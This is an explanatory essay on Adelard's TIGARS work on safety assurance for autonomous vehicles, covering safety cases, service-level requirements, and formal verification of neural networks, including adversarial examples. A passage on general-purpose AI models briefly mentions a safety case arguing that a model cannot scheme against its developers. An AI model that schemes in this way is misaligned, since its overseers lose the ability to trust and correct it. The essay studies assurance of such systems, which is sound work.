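# Adelard's analysis of how machine learning and autonomy disrupt safety assurance

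## Safety cases and the 2019 argument for changing them

Adelard is a London consultancy that advises on the safety of computer-based systems in nuclear power, defence, rail, medicine and air traffic control. Between 2019 and 2021, its engineers worked with City, University of London and partners in Japan to study how machine learning and autonomy affect the established methods of showing that a system is safe. Machine learning software derives its behaviour from data instead of from rules a programmer wrote, and an autonomous system acts without a human operator. The engineers mainly studied an experimental self-driving vehicle. They sketched the argument that such a vehicle is safe and noted where they could not complete it.

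In this field, assurance means giving justified confidence that a system has a stated property. When the property is safety, engineers usually write a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The definition in Adelard's 1998 manual, which Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra repeated in *The future of goal-based assurance cases* in 2004, limits a safety case to "a given application in a given environment". A case for a vehicle on a test track therefore does not show that the same vehicle is safe on a motorway. An assurance case is the same kind of document for any property, such as security or reliability.

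### Safety cases and compliance with standards

Safety cases spread in Britain through regulation, often after accidents. The nuclear industry has used them for reactor design since the 1950s. In 1972 a committee under Lord Robens recommended that those who create a risk be responsible for controlling it, and that they choose their own methods for meeting goals set by regulators. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people, Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended goal-based safety cases for offshore installations. Rushby (2015) notes in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that reportable offshore accidents in Britain fell by more than 75% within a decade. The inquiry led to many other offshore changes at the same time, so the fall is weak evidence that safety cases themselves reduced accidents.

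In the late 1970s, British engineers were preparing for an American reactor design whose shutdown system relied on software. The narrative safety cases of the day gave them no good way to include it, so they began to require an explicit argument connecting the evidence to the safety goals. By the 1990s, specialists wanted that argument to have a visible structure, because reviewers were having to extract it from long stretches of prose.

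Unlike a safety case, a standard typically lists the evidence a developer must produce without explaining why that evidence is enough. The reasons may be recorded only in the committee's minutes, or not at all. Rushby's example is DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, which set 71 objectives for the most critical software without an explicit rationale for them. The safety record behind DO-178C is extremely good. As of 2015, Rushby wrote, nobody had traced a serious airliner incident to faulty software, although investigators had traced some to faulty requirements that the software then carried out. But the missing rationale makes it difficult to justify new methods. DO-178C allows them if the applicant can show that they meet the safety objectives, but the applicant has no stated reasoning to compare them against.

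In 2004, Bishop and colleagues concluded that compliance works well where technology is stable and accepted practice rests on long experience. Where technology changes quickly, they preferred explicit claims about the system, which a developer can support in more than one way. They expected real projects to combine the two approaches and add a bottom-up check that known vulnerabilities do no harm.

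### Claims, arguments and evidence

Adelard's notation for these documents is Claims-Arguments-Evidence, or CAE. A claim is a statement about the system or part of it that can be true or false. Evidence is the factual material at the bottom of the case, such as test results, analyses of the design or records of past use. An argument explains why evidence or smaller claims, called sub-claims, justify the claim above them. A claim that the writer asserts without support is an assumption. CAE also has side claims, which justify a step of the argument. For instance, if a writer splits a claim about a machine into claims about its parts, a side claim must establish that the list of parts is complete.

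The scheme comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958), which described how people argue in law, science and ordinary life. Toulmin held that a claim rests on particular facts, called grounds. A general way of arguing, called a warrant, justifies the step from grounds to claim, and backing supports the warrant. The 1998 manual kept the claim, renamed the grounds "evidence", and merged warrant and backing into "argument". Rushby regards this inheritance as unfortunate because Toulmin dealt with contested subjects such as ethics and aesthetics, where people may not agree even on premises, and gave up the separation of reasoning from subject matter that makes logic checkable. Rushby later joined Robin Bloomfield of Adelard and City in proposing a stricter form of CAE. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) presented it as a manifesto.

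The Goal Structuring Notation, a rival to CAE from the University of York, expresses much the same content with different shapes and arrows. CAE users place more emphasis on justifying each step in writing.

To limit the ways a case can go wrong, Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014), in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, studied the structure of real cases and derived a small set of standard steps from them. There are five of these CAE blocks:

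- Concretion gives a vague part of a claim a more precise definition.
- Decomposition splits a claim into parts, for example by component or by hazard.
- Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something equivalent.
- Calculation or proof derives the claim mathematically from other values or statements.
- Evidence incorporation attaches evidence to a claim that it supports directly.

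The safety case for an imaginary driverless shuttle on a university campus needs all five. Its top claim is that the vehicle is adequately safe. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues observed in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) that claims at this level are too vague for evidence to support or refute. A concretion step therefore replaces the top claim with a more specific one, that on the campus route, in daylight and at no more than 10 km/h, the vehicle's driving injures nobody. The side claim is that the people entitled to accept the risk agree that this is what "adequately safe" means.

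Decomposition by hazard then gives three sub-claims: the shuttle does not hit a person, does not hit another vehicle or a fixed object, and does not leave the road. A hazard analysis has to support the side claim that driving could not injure anyone in any other way.

The claim about hitting a person yields to calculation. A vehicle that travels at speed v, begins to brake t seconds after it detects someone, and slows at a rate a, covers this distance before it stops:

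d = vt + v²/(2a)

At 10 km/h (2.78 m/s), with a delay of one second and a deceleration of 2 m/s², the vehicle stops in about 4.7 m. So the claim follows from three others: the vision system detects anyone in the path up to 8 m ahead, braking begins within a second of detection, and the brakes deliver at least 2 m/s². It also depends on the side claim that nobody steps into the path less than 4.7 m in front of the vehicle. A van parked beside the route would put that in doubt.

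Suppose the engineers tested the brakes on a prototype. A substitution step replaces the claim about the shuttles in service with one about the prototype, plus a side claim that the two have the same brakes, tyres and weight. To show why such substitutions need care, Bloomfield and Rushby describe a case where engineers had used only the previous version of a system to validate a tool for judging test results. They conclude that this validation may be worthless as evidence for the new version if the requirements have changed.

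The remaining claim, that the prototype's brakes deliver at least 2 m/s² on wet tarmac, can be decided by a test. Evidence incorporation attaches the log of forty stops to this claim. The weakest stop in the log measured 2.6 m/s², and a stop at 1.7 m/s² would have refuted the claim.

The claim about the vision system is harder to settle. If the system finds 9,990 of 10,000 people in a set of test photographs, the ten misses refute a claim that it detects every person. The developer could instead make a claim about the rate of misses, but inferring that rate from the test results requires a side claim that the people in the photographs resemble the people on the campus in clothing, posture and lighting. If the developer has no way to support that side claim, the case is unfinished, but the developer knows exactly which claim still needs support.

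The international standard for assurance cases is ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2. The Adelard papers cite the 2011 edition, which the current second edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), replaced in November of that year. The standard sets the terms and structure of an assurance case but prescribes no notation, and an annex maps its vocabulary onto CAE and the Goal Structuring Notation. Its definition of an assurance case requires a "convincing and sound argument", where soundness means valid logic and true premises, but according to the introduction, the standard sets no requirements for the quality of the contents. A weak argument can therefore meet the structural rules, so someone still has to read the case and judge its quality.

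### The 2019 article

Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019) applied safety cases to machine learning in *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance*. They called machine learning a disruptive innovation and argued that it needed an equally disruptive approach to assurance.

Adelard's 2019 argument started from the absence of standards. Developers often justify complex software by showing that it complies with standards, but there were not yet any validated standards, policies or guidance for autonomous systems. Publishing new standards would have weakened this argument without fully answering it, because they would not yet have been validated. DO-178C has earned its authority through decades of aircraft built to it and its predecessors, and no machine learning standard can have such a record when it is first published.

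Bloomfield and colleagues judged that the alternative of putting the vehicle on the road and accumulating experience, which they call "drive to safety", was unlikely to succeed by itself, citing earlier work on the impractical number of miles it would take. Security makes the problem worse, since an attacker can do things to a vehicle that never happened in any trial.

They concluded from these two premises that developers should argue directly about behaviour. The developer states the property that matters, such as a safety property or a level of reliability, and uses every available kind of evidence to argue that the system has it. Compliance with standards and trial driving remain useful, but as evidence for particular claims rather than as a substitute for the whole judgement. Forthcoming standards would have "an important, yet indirect role".

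The inference is reasonable, but it shows only that neither compliance nor driving is enough alone and that something has to combine them. The combined evidence may still not be enough, and for a vision system it may well not be. The article's last step allows for this by using an outline case to find gaps in the evidence, which works whether or not anyone can finish the case. The team worked down from the claims they wanted to make about the vehicle and up from the evidence that existing techniques could supply, and identified a gap wherever that evidence could not support a claim.

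They combined this with a literature review, an assessment of the experimental vehicle, and a look at their industrial partners' development processes. The vehicle contained a mixture of off-the-shelf components, including image recognition and lidar (distance sensing by laser), and they considered its intended use over roughly the following two years. The gaps they reported fall under requirements, security, and verification and validation (checking that a system meets its specification and that the specification is the right one). They left ethics, advanced safety analysis and the modelling of diverse components out of the article. One gap under requirements is that nobody can work out how much a vehicle needs to be trusted until somebody says what it will be used for. Developers who begin with a technology trial and look for the product later tend to postpone saying this.

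Bloomfield and colleagues also asked whether the method's five blocks were adequate for machine learning, or whether cases would need new kinds of step. They gave a firmer answer in their 2020 notes, concluding that the significant new difficulties lay in reasoning and evidence, not in the structure of cases. They also described building a full assurance case for an autonomous vehicle as an open problem.

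By 2019, Adelard had preferred explicit claims over compliance in fast-moving fields for at least fifteen years, as the 2004 paper shows. The newer element was systematically using an incomplete safety case to decide what research machine learning needed. This proposal is more modest than the 2019 paper's title suggests, and probably sounder.

However, an outline case exposes a gap only where somebody has written down a claim. If nobody thought of a hazard, there will be no unsupported claim about it, and the gap can show up only as doubt about the side claim that the list of hazards is complete. Yet the team often left side claims out of their outlines for brevity, as they acknowledge in the 2020 notes and again in a report for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021). They add that a real case would have to spell out and justify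 these claims. That is a fair defence for a finished case, but an outline meant to find gaps is less effective when it omits the claims where the least visible gaps would appear.

A second difficulty is judging how good a safety case is. Most safety arguments are inductive, meaning that the premises make the conclusion likely but do not guarantee it, and Rushby found no generally accepted way to measure how good such an argument is. Assessment therefore depends on human judgement, and people who have spent months building a case for a system tend to notice what supports it. Developers can argue from whatever evidence exists, but this flexibility also lets a poor argument look sound. A fixed list of objectives, whatever its other faults, is less open to this problem.

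The 2019 article does not compare CAE with another method on the same vehicle. The University of York's *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, a web page about the project, concludes that CAE will help researchers explore new mechanisms that could advance safety assurance. The article has nearly the same sentence in its introduction, as the position its authors intend to argue. Adelard also has a commercial interest in that conclusion, because it sells software for building assurance cases. These limitations don't make the gaps less real, because other engineers can check each one without accepting CAE.

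### The project, its funders and its documents

The article came out of TIGARS (Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS). Adelard led the project, with City, University of London, Nagoya University, Kanagawa University and the Japanese company Witz Corporation as partners. Bloomfield, who held posts at both Adelard and City, wrote the article with Heidy Khlaaf, Philippa Ryan and Gareth Fletcher of Adelard. Colleagues from all four partner organisations contributed to the longer notes that followed.

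Part of the money came from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, a partnership between the University of York and the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity. The sources differ on which part of the British government also paid. The article and the 2020 notes acknowledge the Department for Transport, while Adelard's *TIGARS* web page names the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, then the government's adviser on protective security, as joint funder. Both may have contributed, but none of these documents lists them together. Dstl paid for the later work on argument templates under a separate contract.

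The main documents are these:

- September 2019: the article by Bloomfield and colleagues in *Computer*, a magazine of the IEEE Computer Society.
- 28 February 2020: the TIGARS topic notes, eight short papers in two parts, which Bloomfield and colleagues had prepared around the turn of the year.
- April 2020: the Assurance 2.0 manifesto by Bloomfield and Rushby, which they revised in January 2021.
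- 26 February 2021: the final version of the argument templates by Bloomfield and colleagues for Dstl, a report of 135 pages that had gone through three earlier versions since August 2020.

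## Setting requirements: a self-driving golf cart and a parcel delivery service

The TIGARS team studied a modified Yamaha golf cart. They gave it the role of a taxi on private property, with automatic systems to detect obstacles and adjust its speed to the vehicle in front.

The cart senses its surroundings with a stereo camera and a lidar unit. YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), an open-source neural network, finds objects in the camera images and labels them as people, cars and so on. The camera has two lenses, so the software can estimate an object's distance from the difference between the two images. The lidar measures distance separately. The control system chooses a speed based on what is ahead and how far away it is, and brakes if anything comes within a set safety distance.

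The builders combined these off-the-shelf components with their own software. They built the vehicle for research and did not develop it to any automotive standard.

After a single brake instruction, the cart must come to a complete stop before it can accelerate again, even if the way is clear. One false reading is therefore enough to stop it. Bloomfield and colleagues traced this problem to the specification and proposed that the cart should react only after several brake signals in a row. They also noted that stopping in the centre of a junction could be hazardous.

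Their proposal to wait for more signals would also delay necessary stops. Each extra tenth of a second carries the cart another 28 cm at 10 km/h and 1.4 m at 50 km/h. So the right number of signals depends on the cart's speed, which depends on where people intend to use it.

### The outline safety case

The first of the eight TIGARS notes contains an outline safety case for a generic autonomous vehicle. Bloomfield and colleagues built it around three questions: how much trust the system needs, whether it is trustworthy enough when it enters service, and whether it will stay that way as its surroundings change, new threats appear and parts fail.

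The top claim in the outline, that the system meets its key properties, needs a concretion step to define what the system is, a single vehicle or a whole transport service, and which properties count. A slow vehicle in a restricted area and an automatic chauffeur for motorways need very different functions and levels of performance, and they differ in when the vehicle must hand control to a person. The team suggested that published ethical principles, such as those from the European Union's expert group on AI, could help to define the properties. But those principles are too general to determine how far ahead a golf cart must detect a pedestrian, so most of the work of defining the properties remains.

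The team also included a claim that the developer has the competence, commitment and resources to deliver a trustworthy system. They saw a lack of good management as grounds for concern, although good management cannot prove that a vehicle is safe.

To argue that the vehicle is trustworthy when it enters service, the team had to divide a claim about the whole vehicle into claims about its parts. They divided it first by architecture, which means separating the vehicle into parts and then listing the attributes, such as reliability or timing, that matter for each part. The alternative is to divide first by attribute and then work out what each part contributes to it.

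They gave two reasons. First, some attributes apply only to the whole vehicle. Safety is one, since a lidar unit by itself is neither safe nor dangerous. Second, some claims about parts don't come from the vehicle's own requirements, because they support other branches of the case. For example, the supplier of the vision network may have to keep a record of its training data so that engineers can judge a later update, a claim that wouldn't come from dividing up a requirement about stopping distances.

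The claim that the golf cart stops for a pedestrian would divide into claims about the camera, YOLO, the lidar, the control software and the brakes. The claim about YOLO would divide again, into one about the network and one about the computer and supporting code that run it. Attributes such as how often the network misses a person and how long the computer takes to process an image appear only at this level. A side claim is then needed that parts with these attributes together make a cart that stops. It could be false even if every part met its own requirements, for instance if the lidar and camera results reached the control software at different moments.

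For each component, engineers again have to show that they have defined its required behaviour correctly, that it behaves that way when the vehicle enters service, and that it will continue to do so. The first is already difficult for YOLO, because nobody has a precise specification of what a person looks like to a camera. The outline therefore allows for a safety monitor, a simpler component that checks the complex one and can trigger a safe response, so that less depends on YOLO.

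The team excluded trust in suppliers from the project's scope, along with the further justification that a real case would need as designs and software versions change. Leaving out supplier trust is a serious omission because the cart is assembled from other companies' products, and much of the evidence about them would have to come from their makers. The team also said that the lowest-level claims needed more research, especially those about machine learning.

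### Trust depends on the intended use

Developers of autonomous vehicles often start with a platform for trying out technologies and gradually turn it into a product. Bloomfield and colleagues expected this approach to become more common as ready-made machine learning components became easier to buy. It leads to the requirements gap described in their 2019 article, because developers begin trials before anyone has stated what the vehicle will be used for.

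If a few self-driving golf carts serve as taxis on a private estate, their passengers can walk when the carts stop working. But if a city came to rely on thousands of vehicles with the same software, one fault or successful attack could halt them all at once. The 2019 article argued that deployment on this scale brings stricter requirements, which developers should take into account in the early trials and evaluations.

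Alternatively, a developer can build something, learn from it, and add safety and security requirements as the product takes shape. Bloomfield and colleagues objected that this might produce designs that do not scale or, in the extreme case, that nobody could deploy. Suppose a team runs object detection and emergency braking on one computer because that is enough for a demonstration. If the eventual use requires two independent systems, the team will have to redesign the vehicle and repeat much of its testing.

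The objection is plausible, but they gave no example of a project that ended like this. It is also less absolute than it sounds, because the same article says that developers need to work out requirements progressively. Where requirements are largely undefined at the start, it recommends that developers assess whether they can identify them progressively and how this would affect the architecture and the evidence. A reasonable reading is that a developer should state an intended use before the first trial and, whenever that use changes, check whether the existing design and test results still apply.

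The golf cart followed the pattern the article warned about. Its developers had done only preliminary work on security, and Bloomfield and colleagues noted that more was expected as the project matured.

A general-purpose AI model, such as the kind behind a chatbot, has no single stated use. Khlaaf, a co-author of the 2019 article, argued in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that these models had so many possible applications that their risks had become intractable to evaluate. Khlaaf proposed borrowing the operational design domain from automated driving, where it describes the conditions in which a system is designed to work. Developers would then assess each intended use separately, much as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design rather than aircraft in general. External reviewers later met the same problem in a Google DeepMind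 safety case, which argued that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against its developers' wishes. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the case did not define the system that DeepMind would deploy, so it was unclear what was being assured. Feakins, Habli and Morgan, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), likewise insisted that safety work begins with the system and its context, and they counted setting safety requirements among the hardest problems for advanced AI. By contrast, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers reusable templates for systems that lack well-specified boundaries. Templates may help with hazards that exist whatever the customer's purpose, such as assistance with making weapons, but they cannot supply a missing use, and without one nobody can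 say how much harm an ordinary wrong answer would do.

### A stopped vehicle and the service around it

Suppose a driverless taxi develops a serious fault on a fast road, so it pulls onto the shoulder and stops. That is the right response for vehicle safety, but it leaves the passenger stuck beside fast traffic, and an accident may follow if nobody warns the people who need to know.

Bloomfield and colleagues used a case like this to separate the safety of a vehicle from the safety of a service. For the service to be safe, somebody has to arrange other transport for the passenger and recover the vehicle quickly, to shorten the time at risk. Passengers, service managers and maintenance staff all need to know what has happened. The team used the ISO/IEC Guide 51 definition of safety, "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and judged the risk from the user's point of view. In 2020 they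 found no automotive standard that focused on service-level safety or dependability. Existing standards dealt with hazards such as component failures, the limits of sensors, and misuse by drivers.

Engineers therefore cannot get the requirements for a service by adding up the requirements for its vehicles. "Stop when in doubt" is a sensible rule for one golf cart but could block a road if a whole fleet followed it at once. The team recommended starting with requirements for the service, then using them to set requirements for vehicles, roadside sensors and remote computers, and finally for components such as a vision network.

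### The parcel delivery study

Yutaka Matsubara of Nagoya University and Robin Bloomfield tried this approach on a fictional delivery service. A sender puts a package into a driverless vehicle and requests delivery on a smartphone. The operator accepts the request and sends the vehicle to the destination, where the recipient gets a message and unloads the package. If a fault stops the vehicle on the way, the operator tries to restart its system, and if that fails, arranges a replacement vehicle with the maintenance staff.

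They wrote this down as eight specifications, with two more detailed ones for reporting. After a successful delivery the vehicle informs the recipient, and after a serious failure it informs both the recipient and the operator. They expected a first list like this to be incomplete, because service providers usually concentrate on what they want to provide. One weakness is that the vehicle has to report its own failure, which it cannot do if the fault has cut off its power or connection.

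Next, the team drew the service as a diagram, using the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). Each function of the service, such as requesting a delivery or driving to the destination, is a box with inputs and outputs, and the output of one function feeds into others. A function may also have controls, resources and preconditions. Colours show who is responsible for each function. The method comes from research on accidents in which no single part breaks but ordinary variations combine. For example, a message might arrive slightly late and a vehicle set off slightly early, though neither is a fault in itself. While drawing the diagram, before any formal analysis, the team noticed that the specifications lacked several important functions.

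They then compared the service with IEC 62853, an international standard published in 2018. It covers open systems dependability, an approach to keeping a system dependable while its boundaries, functions and environment change. The study used only the part on responding to failures, which has three main aims:

- to continue the service as far as possible, with the least disruption and damage
- to reduce the immediate harm of a failure
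- to reduce longer-term harm, so that the public keeps its confidence in the system and the system keeps improving

Under these aims the standard lists more detailed outcomes. Before any failure, the people responsible should identify the key functions to protect, the faults that could affect them and the goals for dealing with those faults. They should have a specific response ready for each failure they can foresee and a default response for the rest. When something fails, they carry out the response, account for it to everyone concerned, and use what they learned to improve the system's life cycle.

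The team distinguished between resilience to events a system was designed for and resilience to events outside its design, which the designers either dismissed as incredible or did not think of. Engineers can often achieve the first, but the second is much harder. A default response such as "stop, warn and call a person" matters because it is one of the few preparations that do not depend on a correct list of what might go wrong.

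The team repeatedly took an outcome from the standard, restated it as a requirement for the delivery service, and looked for a specification that met it. If they found none, they could revise the requirement, change the specifications, or record why they had to defer the matter. They tracked the results in Goal Structuring Notation and coloured each requirement green if the specifications met it fully, orange if they met it partly, yellow if following existing vehicle standards might meet it, and red if it needed further development or could be judged only in operation.

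By the end, the model contained more than 20 additional specifications, at least twice as many as the team started with. Twelve outcomes still lacked full support, for the reasons in this table.

| Outcomes without full support | What was still missing |
|---|---|
| Identifying the key functions and setting goals for their protection | A detailed hazard analysis of the service; the team had only brainstormed |
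| Identifying faults and setting goals for dealing with them | Hazard and risk analysis of both the service and the vehicle |
| Responding flexibly to failures | Evaluation over the whole life cycle, especially in operation |
| Giving stakeholders the information they need | Analysis under the other parts of IEC 62853 |
| Keeping users' confidence and trust | Evaluation over the whole life cycle, especially in operation |

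Seven of the twelve unmet outcomes concern preparation for failure, including the basic step of identifying which functions to protect. This limits what the new specifications can achieve, because engineers who have not decided which functions matter most cannot be sure they have added protection in the right places. The unmet outcomes about trust and flexibility are less troubling, because no design document could have settled them.

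The restated requirements varied in how specific they were. For immediate harm, the team added detail to the standard's general wording by naming resuming the delivery and compensating the user. Several others merely repeat the standard with the words "autonomous delivery service" inserted. Under the method, service providers were to specify details such as uptime, downtime and the damage to avoid, but the study's requirements give no figures for any of them. No test result could refute a requirement to continue the service "as much as possible", just as none could refute a claim that a vehicle is "adequately safe".

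Matsubara and Bloomfield showed that the method finds omissions, but they drew the broader conclusion that it was an effective way to improve the service's resilience. They applied their own method to an invented service and did not compare it with another method, so the study cannot show whether an ordinary design review would have found the same 20 specifications, or whether adding them would prevent any harm. They listed use on a real development project as future work.

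A vision network may perform worse when its environment changes, for instance when snow covers the road. An engineer looking only at the network would probably ask for a better one. Someone looking at the whole service could also consider monitoring the network's performance, retraining it, or having another system take over part of the task. The team recommended choosing among these options at service level, where someone can compare them.

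### Claims about future behaviour

A safety case that ends when the vehicle enters service leaves out most of the vehicle's life, so the third question in the outline safety case leads to three further claims: that the agreed changes are adequate, that people make them, and that somebody detects the need for change and is accountable for the outcome.

Makoto Takeyama and Yoshiki Kinoshita of Kanagawa University explained in the TIGARS notes why autonomous vehicles make such claims difficult. Expectations of the vehicles are vague and keep changing. Suppliers update machine learning components, and the vehicle's developer may not know the effects. No single organisation fully understands or controls the result. They concluded that failures are inevitable and that developers should set up a life cycle that is ready for them.

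IEC 62853 describes that life cycle through four process views. Each view groups activities that serve one purpose but happen at different stages of a system's life.

- Consensus building keeps an explicit agreement among stakeholders about what the system should do, and enough common understanding to deal with events that the agreement did not foresee.
- Accountability achievement settles in advance what follows if somebody breaks the agreement, including who owes a remedy to whom.
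- Failure response combines automatic reactions with human intervention, and feeds the experience back into the design.
- Change accommodation keeps the system fit for its purpose as requirements, surroundings or the purpose itself change.

If the parcel service extended its hours into the night, all four would apply. Engineers would have to check that the vehicles detect people in the dark. Customers, and perhaps residents along the route, would have to agree to the change. Somebody would have to decide who pays for a damaged parked car and who collects a broken-down vehicle during the night.

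Takeyama and Kinoshita treated accountability, including remedies, as a major basis for accepting these systems, because assurance about the future can never be perfect. This is a reasonable account of why people might accept a service, but compensation makes collisions less likely only by giving the operator an incentive to prevent them. In a safety case, compensation belongs under a claim that the remaining risk is acceptable, and it cannot replace evidence that the risk is low.

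They also held that a claim about future behaviour concerns the system's life cycle, not the system itself. Engineers can test the current vehicle, but not the version that will be on the road in three years. By then, a supplier may have replaced the vision network and the operator may have changed the route. But engineers can already examine the arrangements for handling such changes.

In another of the notes, in the second part of the collection by Bloomfield and colleagues, Takeyama and Kinoshita, writing with Shuji Kinoshita, instead make the claim about the system, though it typically leads to further claims about the system's life cycle. This wording fits a safety case better. A passenger in three years' time will want to know whether the vehicle is safe, and a well-run life cycle is a reason to expect that it will be. Inferring safety from the life cycle requires a side claim that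 people who follow this life cycle will produce safe versions of the vehicle.

That side claim rests on evidence that people followed a good process, which Adelard had wanted to rely on less. A future version of the vehicle has no behaviour to examine yet, so the argument has to rely more on process evidence. Records of how well the organisation handled earlier updates and failures would strengthen the argument, but a new service has none.

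To make the life cycle easier to check, the Kanagawa group modelled it mathematically as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places. In Bloomfield and colleagues' account, each token represents a product of the work, such as a design or software, together with the evidence that it meets the conditions for its current place. A stage of the life cycle moves the token on only if the evidence satisfies the conditions for the next place. For instance, a retrained version of YOLO could move from "trained" to "in service" only with the required test results and approvals. Several tokens can move at once, so the model can represent an operator restoring the service after a failure while engineers work on a permanent repair.

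The model can also run as a workflow engine that checks these conditions during a project. In 2020, the accompanying guidance on what evidence to collect and how to deploy the whole scheme across an industry was still being planned. The update process is also a security target, because an attacker who can get a false update approved doesn't need to attack the vehicle directly.

A workflow engine can check that the evidence for an update is present and that the right person has approved it, but someone still has to decide which test results would justify putting a retrained network on the road. Engineers had not decided this for the original network either.

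## Proving properties of neural networks

A mathematical proof could settle more about a vision network than any number of test results, because a test covers only the inputs that somebody tried. Formal verification uses mathematics to establish that a system has a stated property. In the notation of *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), the task for a network f is to decide whether

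ψ(f(x)) is true for every x in X

where X is the set of inputs that matter and ψ is the property that engineers require of the output. A program called a verifier looks for a counterexample, an input in X whose output breaks the property. If it finds one, the engineers have a specific fault to examine. If it can show that none exists, they have a proof.

Engineers can often establish such a property of ordinary software from its source code, because the code contains the rules that a programmer chose. In the fourth of the notes by Bloomfield and colleagues, Heidy Khlaaf and Philippa Ryan explained why this fails for machine learning. A network's design determines how it learns, but not what it will learn. YOLO's source code consists largely of instructions for multiplying and adding numbers. Whether the program detects a pedestrian depends on the weights, which are numbers set during training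 and loaded from a file. With other weights, the same code would detect other objects. Engineers still need to check the code for faults, but a network can miss people even if its code has none.

### Pointwise robustness

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network gives a wrong answer. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the problem in 2013. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues soon found a fast way to produce them, the fast gradient sign method. For each number in the input, it calculates whether raising or lowering that number would increase the network's error, then shifts every number by the same small amount in the direction that increases the error.

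Pointwise robustness is the property that no such example exists near a given input. A classifier f is robust at an input x within distance r if

f(y) = f(x) for every y no further than r from x.

Many later papers call this local robustness.

Suppose a classifier receives two numbers, a and b, and computes the score 2a − b. It answers "person" if the score is above zero and "road" otherwise. The input (1, 1) has a score of 1, so the answer is "person". If each number may change by up to r, the most harmful change lowers a by r and raises b by r:

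2(1 − r) − (1 + r) = 1 − 3r

The score stays above zero as long as r is less than 1/3. At exactly 1/3, the input (2/3, 4/3) reaches the decision boundary, so the classifier's radius at (1, 1) is 1/3 if distance means the largest change to any one number. Measured in a straight line, the nearest point on the boundary is 1/√5, or about 0.45, away, so a radius means little unless its author also says how to measure distance.

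The same arithmetic explains why images are vulnerable. If a score depends on 10,000 pixel values with weights of 1 or −1, changing each value by 0.001 can move the score by 10, because the effects add up even though no single pixel changes visibly.

### The three methods that the team reviewed

One line of algebra was enough for the two-number classifier because its score is linear. Deep networks are not linear, and many use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive values unchanged and replace negative values with zero. If each unit were fixed as "on" or "off", the remaining problem would be linear, but 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) possible combinations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

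Khlaaf and Ryan reviewed three attempts. In 2010, Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella replaced the smooth functions inside a network with simpler approximations that a logic solver could handle. Whenever the solver found a counterexample that did not apply to the real network, they refined the approximation. Their networks had a single hidden layer between input and output. According to Khlaaf and Ryan, the network Pulina and Tacchella studied had fewer than a dozen hidden neurons. Katz and colleagues put the method's limit at 20.

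Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, searched for misclassifications layer by layer. The TIGARS note says this method handled six layers and hundreds of neurons, which understates the networks they tried. These included a digit classifier with 600,810 parameters and VGG16, a photograph classifier with 138 million. But they searched only part of each network. They varied at most 150 of the 21,632 values in the digit network's first layer, and 20,000 of about 3.2 million in a layer of VGG16. A search that found nothing had therefore covered less than 1% of the layer's values, and an attacker is free to change the others. Khlaaf and Ryan objected to the method for this reason, and the figures support their objection. The search was more convincing as a way to find errors. In about 20 minutes, it altered a picture of a stop sign so that a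 network classified it as a speed limit of 30.

Reluplex treats the network as a whole. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. Each ReLU gets two variables, one for its input and one for its output, whose values may temporarily violate the ReLU function. Reluplex repairs these violations one at a time and splits a unit into its "on" and "off" cases only after repeated repairs have failed.

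For example, a network might have one input x between 0 and 1 and two ReLUs. One unit receives x, the other receives −x, and the network's output is the sum of their outputs. To check whether the network's output can be 0.5 or more, Reluplex starts with every value at zero. The network's output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5, which requires the first unit to output 0.5. That unit's input is still zero, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5, and x must rise to match. The second unit now receives −0.5 and correctly outputs zero. All the values are consistent, so x = 0.5 is an example that meets the condition, and Reluplex found it without splitting either unit.

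### Checking an aircraft collision-avoidance system

Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system advises the aircraft to turn weakly or strongly to the left or right, or reports that it is clear of conflict and can keep its course. The developers first built the system as a lookup table matching situations to advice. The table took up more than 2 GB, a concern for certified aircraft hardware, so they trained 45 small networks to replace it, which together take up less than 3 MB.

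Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the two speeds. Each possible piece of advice gets a score, and the lowest score wins. Engineers had earlier tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of encounters can rule out an error somewhere between them. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including these:

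| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| For a distant and much slower aircraft, the "clear of conflict" score stays below a set limit | Proof for 41 networks, no answer in time for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proof for 1 network, counterexamples for 35 |
| With another aircraft directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | Proof for all 42 networks checked |
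| For a nearby aircraft approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proof for the 1 network checked |
| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | No answer in time for the 1 network checked |
| With a large vertical separation and previous advice of "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Counterexample for the 1 network checked |

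The 41 proofs in the first row took about 110 hours of computing. The counterexample in the last row was an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. It confirmed a discrepancy already seen in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The developers accepted the 35 failures in the second row because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, so the requirement was stricter than they needed.

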